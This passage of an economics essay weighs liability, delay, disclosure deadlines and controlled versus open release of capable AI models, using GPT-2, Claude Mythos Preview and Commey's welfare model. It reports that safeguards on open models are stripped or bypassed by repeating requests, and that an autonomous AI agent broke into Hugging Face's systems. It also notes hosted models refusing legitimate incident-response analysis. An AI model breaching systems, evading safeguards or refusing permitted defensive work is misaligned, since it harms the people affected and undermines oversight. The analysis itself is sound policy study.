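where p(x) is the chance of an accident after spending x, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a firm can't pay more than it has.

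Suppose a firm worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm. For $300 million, it could buy safeguards that reduce the chance of this harm from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so society would want the firm to buy them. But the firm can lose only $10 billion, so even if victims are certain to sue, the safeguards reduce its expected payments by just $100 million, and it won't buy them. Liability gives the firm a tenth of the incentive it should have, or a twentieth if the chance of a suit is 50%.

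In Shavell's model, a firm with $10 billion in assets that is certain to be sued takes precautions suited to a $10 billion disaster, however much worse the real one could be. The harm from a pandemic would far exceed any company's assets. Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of 20 million deaths comes to $200 trillion if each death is valued at $10 million. A law could require firms to carry insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance through premiums, but insurers also have limited assets and would need an estimate of the added risk to set those premiums.

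Victims may also be unable to win their lawsuits. Hasnas (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and the Common Law*, argues for leaving the regulation of speech to civil lawsuits, partly because they make suppression difficult. A plaintiff has to prove that the speech more likely than not caused a real harm, while a legislature can act on speculation. This burden of proof helps protect against official censorship, but it also means that many harmful releases of dangerous information would go unpunished.

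Suppose a release raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.9%, and an attack then happens. The chance that it wouldn't have happened without the release is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. Without further evidence, the plaintiff loses, even though the release nearly doubled the risk. Records of an attacker's conversations with a hosted AI model might supply that evidence. Whoever releases a paper or open weights has no such records.

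Shavell found that regulation and liability usually work best together. A regulator who can't see each firm's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives the dangerous ones a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims seldom sue, no firm will do more than the standard requires, and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone. This is probably the case for a small firm that might cause a pandemic.

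Penalties can also discourage firms from learning about their own risks. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that can spend resources on either developing a product or investigating its harms. The regulator needs proof of harm to fine the firm, but may be able to ban the product without it. If the regulator would allow the product while its harm is unknown, an investigation can only bring the firm a fine. If the regulator would ban it, evidence might save the product, but a maximum fine would take all the profit. In both cases, the firm has no reason to investigate.

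Figueroa and colleagues conclude that getting firms to look for harm can require rules that would otherwise be inefficient, such as lower fines for products with large expected harm. They would reserve bans without proof of harm for cases where the expected harm is very large. The same trade-off applies to developers who test their own models, since a law that punishes every bad result gives them a reason to run fewer tests.

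### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds the possibility of learning after release. In its model, a firm tests a product and then either abandons or launches it. Once the product is on sale, everyone learns more about whether it is harmful. A regulator can control the launch, order a withdrawal, charge the firm for harm, or combine these.

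The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If the firm captures the whole benefit and can pay for all the harm, making it do so is enough, because its interests then match society's. If other people share in the benefit, full liability makes the firm too cautious.

A hypothetical product earns its maker $5 million a year. If it is safe, society, including the firm, gains $20 million a year. If it is harmful, other people lose $45 million a year, for a net loss of $40 million after counting the firm's earnings. Ignoring the value of learning more, society should keep the product on sale as long as the chance that it is safe is above 67%. A firm that had to pay for the full $45 million of harm would withdraw the product if that chance fell below 89%. If the firm had to pay $15 million instead, it would withdraw the product below 67%, as society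 should.

But with the lower charge, the firm gets only a quarter of society's gains and bears only a quarter of its losses, so it has too little reason to pay for tests and tends to launch too early. Henry and colleagues therefore add approval. When the benefits to others are moderate, they would set approval and withdrawal at their ideal levels and use some liability to stop firms from spending too long testing poor products. When those benefits are large, they would drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient, so that firms keep testing.

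Their comparison of industries roughly fits this pattern. Ordinary products rarely need approval, and liability is important. Aircraft makers face both lenient certification and liability. Drug companies must run long clinical trials, but few liability claims against them succeed unless they hid evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, the model supports earlier approval and no liability.

Scientists are an extreme case, because they capture very little of the benefit from what they publish. Full liability could stop a scientist from publishing a paper that is very probably harmless and worth millions to other people. Yet it would add little deterrence against a catastrophe, because the scientist would lose everything they own whether the damage was $10 million or $100 billion.

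The argument for lenient approval also depends on being able to withdraw a product that turns out badly. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities that are costly to undo, and when a regulator should promise not to reconsider an approval. Lenient approval is easier to defend for a hosted model, which can be withdrawn, than for a pathogen paper or open weights.

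## Delaying a release: what can be gained by waiting

A reviewer who can't decide whether to permit a release can postpone the choice. Delay keeps both options open, whereas publishing a paper or a model's weights can't be undone. Economists analyzed the value of keeping options open in two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and an article by Claude Henry. They considered decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will know more about the wilderness in a few years, leaving it alone for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits.

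This extra value is called option value. Economists often call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" has a second meaning that depends on people's dislike of risk. According to the OECD, quasi-option value arises when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and delay gives a chance to learn more.

### A two-period example

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods and have a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 80.

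| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 0.2 × 80 | 4 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Refuse, since releasing late would be worth 10 − 16 = −6 | 0 |

Releasing now passes the ordinary test because its expected value, 4, is more than zero. But if waiting would reveal whether the loss would occur, the reviewer should compare that 4 with the expected value of waiting, which is 8, and wait. If p is the chance of the loss, releasing now is worth 20 − 80p and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 14%, and waiting is better at any higher risk. A reviewer who ignored the chance to learn would permit the release at any risk below 25%.

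The stricter test applies only because the release is irreversible. Suppose instead that the developer hosts the model and that, if dangerous, it does 40 of harm in each period it stays online. Leaving it online for both periods carries the same expected harm as before, but the developer can now release it, learn after one period whether it is dangerous, and switch it off if it is. This strategy is worth 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, and the total of 10 is better than waiting.

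Few reviews are completely accurate. If reviewers never raise a false alarm but miss 30% of dangerous releases, waiting is worth 3.8, slightly less than releasing at once. If they miss only 10%, it is worth 6.6. A reviewer who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what test someone will run in the meantime and how often it would catch a real danger.

Delay can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it, provided defenders use the time to prepare. If they could cut the possible loss from 80 to 20, releasing after one period would be worth 6. If they could cut it only to 40, releasing after one period would be worth 2, less than the 4 from releasing immediately. If a delay brings neither knowledge nor protection, it only postpones the benefits.

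### Can society learn about AI by waiting?

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that they assumed it would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. One disagreement between economists about AI is largely over whether people would similarly learn about its harms with time, even if no one used it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be harmful. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. An article in Quartz on the model explains that it is easier to change course before many industries depend on the technology.

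Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology is worth more if it is safe but does more damage if it isn't, and the second effect is stronger when the damage is large enough.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replied that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn about harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals harms sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are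 hard to assess in a laboratory. In a draft of the paper, Gans (2024) also noted that uncertainty about future rules can deter innovation, citing research by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended.

Small experiments are a possible compromise, which an article in Project Syndicate proposes as an alternative to pausing AI development. In the two-period example, suppose the developer first releases the product to a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the benefits and of the possible harm. This trial has an expected value of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If it reveals the truth, the full release that follows is worth 8, for a total of 7.4. This is nearly as good as learning by waiting, and much better than an immediate full release.

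But the calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users. If one user could cause the entire loss, the trial would carry the full expected loss of 16 and the total would be −7. A school system can try out a chatbot in ten schools and stop if the pupils learn less, but a method for making a pathogen can't be released on trial in this way. Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that spread gradually and leave time to react, while Acemoglu and Lensman's caution fits better where the first serious harm might be irreversible. In the pathogen case, though, their approach still requires a way to learn without release, such as the laboratory trials of AI help described earlier.

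### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers have the longest experience with planned delays. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after a fixed period. The delay protects users if the maker repairs the flaw in that time. Keeping the flaw secret forever isn't safe, because it already exists on people's computers and an attacker may find it independently.

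Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long to delay disclosure. In their model, a public body decides when to disclose a flaw and the software's maker decides when to issue a repair. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically takes longer than it should. The public body can speed up the repair by shortening the delay before disclosure.

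Suppose a company can repair a flaw in 90 days, or in 30 if it spends an extra $1 million. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $50,000 a day to attackers who have found it themselves, and the company bears a tenth of that. Finishing 60 days early would save customers $3 million but save the company only $300,000, so it takes the full 90 days. If the finder promises to publish the flaw on day 30, and publication would raise customers' losses to $500,000 a day, taking 90 days would cost the company $3 million. It therefore spends the extra $1 million and finishes by day 30.

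If the company could not finish before day 90 however much it spent, the same deadline would cost customers an extra $27 million. A deadline is useful when the maker has been slow by choice, but harmful when it can't go any faster. Arora and colleagues also found that more time doesn't always produce a better repair.

The best-known deadline is set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and Willis (2020) describes a 14-day extension for makers that expect to finish within those extra days. Under the 2020 rules, the team normally waits until day 90 even if the fix comes earlier, so that users have time to install it.

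Google (2015) claimed that deadlines appeared to speed up repairs. Software makers had fixed 154 of the flaws that Project Zero reported, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the fixed flaws reported since October 2014, the share was 95%. The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google published it in February 2015 and counted only completed repairs, so a flaw reported after mid-November could be counted only if the maker had fixed it within 90 days.

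Schoen (2022) gives results for all 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors fixed 351 of them (93.4%), declined to fix 14 and had not yet fixed the other 11. The average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over the three years.

These figures show that large companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much of the improvement the deadline caused, since every flaw in the data had one. Schoen suspected that companies had also learned from each other. In remarks PortSwigger quoted, he warned that makers may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others, partly because they know the team will publish. A 2010 study by Arora, Telang and two colleagues offers a better comparison, between public flaws and those still secret. It found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to issue a fix at any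 given moment.

### GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, in stages during 2019. It said people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam, so when it announced the model in February, it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

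OpenAI used the nine months to collect evidence. In Cornell University surveys, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. Other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on without other checks. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

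This resembles the small experiment in the example above, because each stage produced evidence about the next. But the evidence was limited. A lack of known misuse could mean either that the smaller versions were harmless or that nobody had detected the misuse, and it was a weak basis for predicting what people would do with a better model. Each stage was also irreversible, since OpenAI published the weights.

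The last part of the delay probably protected very little. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility than the version made public in August. That same month, two recent Brown graduates published their own replica of the full model. The delay also did only modest harm, because researchers could work with the smaller versions in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders a head start

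When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it delayed public release mainly to protect people. Anthropic (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could get a similar tool. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction reasonable in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

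The first results came six weeks later, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had repaired, though Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. For these it published how many flaws had been reported to maintainers and how many had been repaired. The figures for all severities on 22 May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by the software engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models.

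| Date in 2026 | Severity | Reported | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | All | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The first count came while Anthropic was still withholding all models of this class from the public. In June it released Fable 5, which Mondaq (2026) describes as essentially Mythos with safeguards.

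Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason was much weaker by November. The 90 days had run out in August for all 1,596 reports in the May total, yet maintainers had repaired only 629 flaws. Even if every repair was for one of those reports, about 60% of them had no recorded repair. Some probably didn't need one, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 to maintainers without an independent check and later found many duplicates. Still, a repair rate of at most about 40% is far below the 93% that Schoen reported for Project Zero.

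The difference probably depends largely on who makes the repairs. Project Zero reports mostly to large companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which can assign more engineers when a deadline approaches, while a volunteer with a full-time job often can't put in more hours. Anthropic reported that business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code.

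A strict deadline would not help much here, and it might expose users to thousands of unrepaired flaws. In June the security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings within its own 90-day limit. Publishing them on time would have kept Anthropic's promise, but it would also have helped attackers if maintainers had not yet repaired the flaws.

Outsiders have struggled to check Anthropic's figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the case for restricting it is weaker.

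In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) compared two of Anthropic's public records about five months into the programme. The dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, but the more detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the maintainers are right, the raw counts exaggerate the danger that the delay was meant to remove.

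Garrity also took the 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn as a reason to doubt its accuracy. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when replacing it with an edited one. The same page defines a repair as a patch that the maintainer has made, so users who haven't installed it may still be exposed.

The protection the delay can bring depends on how long it lasts and how fast flaws are repaired. On 2 June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this kind within six to twelve months. Between May and November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers of open-source software repaired about three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to repair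 the 4,458 flaws still outstanding in November, even if no new reports arrived. Not all of those flaws are dangerous, and maintainers may deal with the worst first, but six to twelve months is too short to repair most of them.

At the same rate, another month of delay would yield about 100 more open-source repairs, plus whatever the partners fixed in their own code. The reviewer has to weigh these repairs against the losses of defenders without access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. The delay would be worth more if it brought more repairs per month, or if defenders were more likely to finish the important ones before attackers get a similar model. In August the company offered the successor model, Mythos 5, to more defenders and announced a $35 million fund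 for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). If the money pays for maintainers' time, it may help open-source users more than a longer delay would.

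## Comparing controlled access, delay and open release of AI models

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview combined controlled access with a head start for defenders. A developer could also publish a model's weights, either immediately or after a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026), a preprint, is probably the most direct attempt so far to frame the choice among these options in terms of welfare economics. It has the same basic parts as Posner's formula, but accounts for how long restraint would delay each group that might use the model. It compares four policies.

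| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model and decides who can use it |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights with safeguards |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, trained to refuse harmful requests |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards |

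While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or well-funded criminal groups, might steal the weights, train their own model on the hosted model's answers, or download a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so their number grows when weights become public. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

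The welfare from a policy is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the yearly benefit at time t, including privacy, competition and local control, and H(t) is the yearly expected harm. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts both to present value, and the integral adds them up over all future years. I is a one-time loss for harms that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Part of H comes from misuse by opportunistic attackers. The rest depends on how far sophisticated attackers' capability exceeds the defenders', and each increase in that gap does more harm than the last.

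The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year, so a loss one year away counts for about 70% of its size and a loss ten years away for about 3%. This rate may be reasonable for software flaws that somebody will soon fix. But if an analyst used the same rate to calculate I, a pandemic a decade after the release would count for almost nothing.

### Whom does restraint delay?

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

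The discounted time for which a group can expect to have a substitute is

A = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

This comes to 2.09 years for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders, compared with 2.86 for someone with access from the first day. A always rises with λ, so restraint gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

A reviewer can also apply the earlier added-risk calculation to each group separately, to estimate how much an immediate release would add to its capability by a given date. If the model adds q to the capability of a group that lacks a substitute, release adds q × e^(−λt) by year t, because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still lack one. After one year, that chance is about 39% for the baseline attackers and 50% for the defenders, so a model equally useful to both would add more to the defenders. Opportunistic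 attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly the full q.

Release can still help attackers more than defenders, even if attackers find substitutes faster, when the model is much more useful to attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much out of the model. After a year, release has added 0.68 to the attackers' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'.

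### When open release overtakes control

Commey derives a threshold from a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Suppose sophisticated attackers with permanent access would do harm with a present value of $100 million. Suppose also the other effects of publishing the weights (help to defenders, wider benefits, opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss) add up to a net gain of $20 million. If attackers could never find a substitute, control would be better than publication by $80 million.

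If attackers can find a substitute for the model, they will do part of the $100 million of harm even under controlled access. That part is λ ÷ (λ + ρ) of the total, where λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. When it reaches 80%, open release adds only $20 million of harm, which its other effects exactly offset. At a discount rate of 0.35, this happens when λ is 1.4 a year, an average wait of about 8.6 months. If attackers find substitutes faster than that, open release is better.

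In general, let θ be control's advantage when attackers have no substitute, divided by the harm they would do with permanent access. Here θ is 0.8. The threshold rate is

λ* = ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)

A threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If the other effects of publication are a net loss, control is better no matter how quickly attackers find substitutes. If those effects are a net gain of more than $100 million, open release is better even if attackers would never find a substitute. If an attacker already has an equivalent model, the $100 million drops out of the comparison, but the reviewer still has to weigh opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss against the benefits.

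### Will defenders use the head start in time?

A defender-first window creates a head start only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the bracket adjusts that chance for the window's limited length. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, which corresponds to an average time of about five months, and the best window is 1.72 years. The fraction is then about 0.725 and the bracket 0.997, so defenders succeed with probability 0.72.

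Commey also gives a case in which the window usually fails. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and extending it forever would raise that only to 11.1%. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about 20%, so a developer in this position should focus on speeding up repairs rather than extending the delay.

### The ranking, and how far to trust it

The full model ranks the four policies using illustrative values that Commey chose. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and only the differences between policies matter because the developer already has the model. To see how the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of them, first within the main ranges and then within narrower and wider ones.

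| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations won, main ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The window performs best in the baseline by a small margin. Its best length, 1.72 years, is also close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so that figure is not a recommendation.

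The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose to illustrate competing effects, whether or not the values in them are likely, so the 43.6% is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the best policy. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations in the narrow ranges and 32.3% in the wide ones, a difference that comes only from the choice of ranges. Within the main ranges, it wins 2.5% when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. For a reviewer with good evidence that misuse would be high, the 38.2% is the relevant figure, not the overall one.

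Counting wins also ignores their size. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 are by less than 0.01 units. A policy that wins narrowly in most combinations and loses by a wide margin in a few could have lower expected welfare than one that rarely wins.

The extra benefits of wider release affect the comparison at least as much as the speed of substitution. Controlled access is the best option in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5% when they are in the highest. Its share falls less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, between the slowest and fastest quarters of attackers' substitution rates. People who focus on whether attackers have alternatives may therefore overlook the input that determines which option is best.

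The size of the irreversible loss can also determine which policy is best. Under Commey's formulas, controlled access becomes the best policy if the loss for safeguarded open weights rises from its baseline of 0.38 to about 1.2 and everything else stays the same. Even the wide ranges stop at 0.90, so the results are informative about releases whose worst outcomes are serious but limited, such as many cyberattacks, and much less informative about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

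A developer's own preference is poor evidence about which policy is best for everyone. Controlled access protects the developer's subscription revenue whether or not it delays attackers. Open release can make the developer's model the industry standard while misuse harms other people.

### How far behind are open models?

Nobody has measured most of these inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute. The nearest evidence on that delay is how long open models take to match closed ones, since an attacker can download an open model.

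Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many tests to estimate how far open models lagged behind the best models of any kind from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model had to have the higher score, not just a score too close to tell apart.

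Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best models, so the data omits them. This omission matters to a reviewer deciding whether to withhold a model, who wants to know when others will match that model rather than the ones already on sale.

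The lag in cyber tasks seems to be similar or slightly longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks that test specific skills, and one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

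These results don't show that an open model would match Mythos Preview within seven months. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview, which AISI considers one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The later Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, as The Decoder reported. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

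If attackers had to wait four to seven months for a substitute, λ would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, well above the baseline of 0.95. The baseline may also overstate how quickly defenders work. The repair rate for Anthropic's open-source reports was at most about 40% after more than five months, which suggests a μ of roughly 1.1 instead of 2.5, though duplicates may make the repair rate look too low. The table shows the chance that defenders finish first if the window is long enough not to matter.

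| Attackers' average wait | Defenders finish at 2.5 a year | Defenders finish at 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months (baseline) | 72% | 54% |
| 7 months | 59% | 39% |
| 4 months | 45% | 27% |

These chances are probably somewhat too low if open models trail by a steady lag. A constant λ means that a substitute is as likely to arrive tomorrow as on any later day, but an open model that is always about seven months behind gives defenders most of those seven months. Baseline defenders would have a 77% chance of finishing in time with a fixed seven-month lag, instead of 59%, and a 57% chance with a fixed four-month lag, instead of 45%.

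Faster substitution also changes the baseline ranking. If attackers wait an average of seven months or less for a substitute, publishing safeguarded weights immediately scores better than any window under Commey's formulas. But this result is fragile, because nobody knows the cost of opportunistic misuse precisely enough to distinguish the baseline of 0.62 a year from the values that would reverse it. With a seven-month wait, a two-year window beats immediate release again if that cost is above about 0.73 a year. With a four-month wait, the threshold is about 0.89.

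The lag also only roughly indicates how quickly anyone can act. Attackers may steal a model before an open one matches it, or they may lack the hardware to run the open one. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors. But running costs can be low for those who have the hardware. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

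Defenders can download the same open models as attackers, so a short lag raises both groups' rates and doesn't show that attackers are faster. Commey treats the two groups' waits as independent, which is a poor fit when one publication ends the wait for both.

### The case for open weights

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights let people without that money build on such a model, for example by adapting it to a minority language or to medical notes. Users can run the model on their own computers without sending private data to another company. More outsiders can also look for flaws, although they may not find them. Some safety research needs the weights because it studies what happens inside the model, not only its answers.

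An incident in July 2026 shows how open weights can help defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that the company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

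This drawback of controlled access doesn't by itself show that developers should publish their most capable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, and the attacker was an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards. A hosted service could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders. The case for keeping an adequate open model available to defenders is stronger than the case for publishing each new frontier model.

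### The case against, and whether safeguards last

If many products are built on one open model, a flaw in the model spreads to all of them, and the developer can't patch other people's copies.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In the baseline, Commey accepts that sophisticated attackers can do this but assumes that safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Recent tests give reason to doubt that figure, at least for cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block work on attacks at all. When a model does refuse, a casual user may give up more easily than a professional tester.

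Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for casual users. This matters because the ranking depends heavily on how much misuse the safeguards deter. With the other baseline values unchanged, controlled access beats immediate open release if safeguards deter less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse. If they deter less than about 18%, it also beats a two-year defender-first window.

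Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data seems to give more lasting protection than teaching the model to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against deliberate retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful capabilities. Leaving material out can't stop a user from supplying the missing information later. It is probably less useful for software flaws than for pathogens, since repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

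Tse and colleagues want developers to judge open weights by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from them, and to set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities than they would for a hosted model. Under their framework, developers can publish the weights of green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. The framework has no method for quantifying the benefits of release, so it can't replace a welfare comparison, but it is right to assess the version an attacker could make.

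Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework and so has a commercial interest in keeping open release acceptable, though it does accept some limits that are to its own disadvantage. The framework describes how security partners tested GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before wider access, and how the full weights were published only after safety evaluations. This resembles a defender-first window, and it may also be too short if it ends before users have installed the security fixes. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers, for roughly $1,000 each.

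## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody has measured most of the inputs to Commey's ranking of release policies, and the two sides of the H5N1 dispute gave estimates of the chance of an accident that differed by a factor of millions. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes of a choice but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein argues in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that such uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and may affect decisions about AI.

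Reviewers often know something about the probability, but not enough to decide. In the first worked example of Posner's formula, restraint cost $250 million, the disaster's cost had a present value of about $86.3 billion, and the break-even probability was 0.29%. Suppose experts can only say that the added risk is between 0.05% and 1%. The break-even probability falls within that range, so reviewers can't tell whether the risk is high enough to justify restraint.

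| Choice | Expected loss if the added risk is 0.05% | Expected loss if it is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $43 million | $863 million | $613 million |
| Restrain | $250 million | $250 million | $207 million |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. If the added risk is 1%, releasing loses $863 million, while the best choice would have lost $250 million, so the regret is $613 million.

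### Where the decision rules disagree

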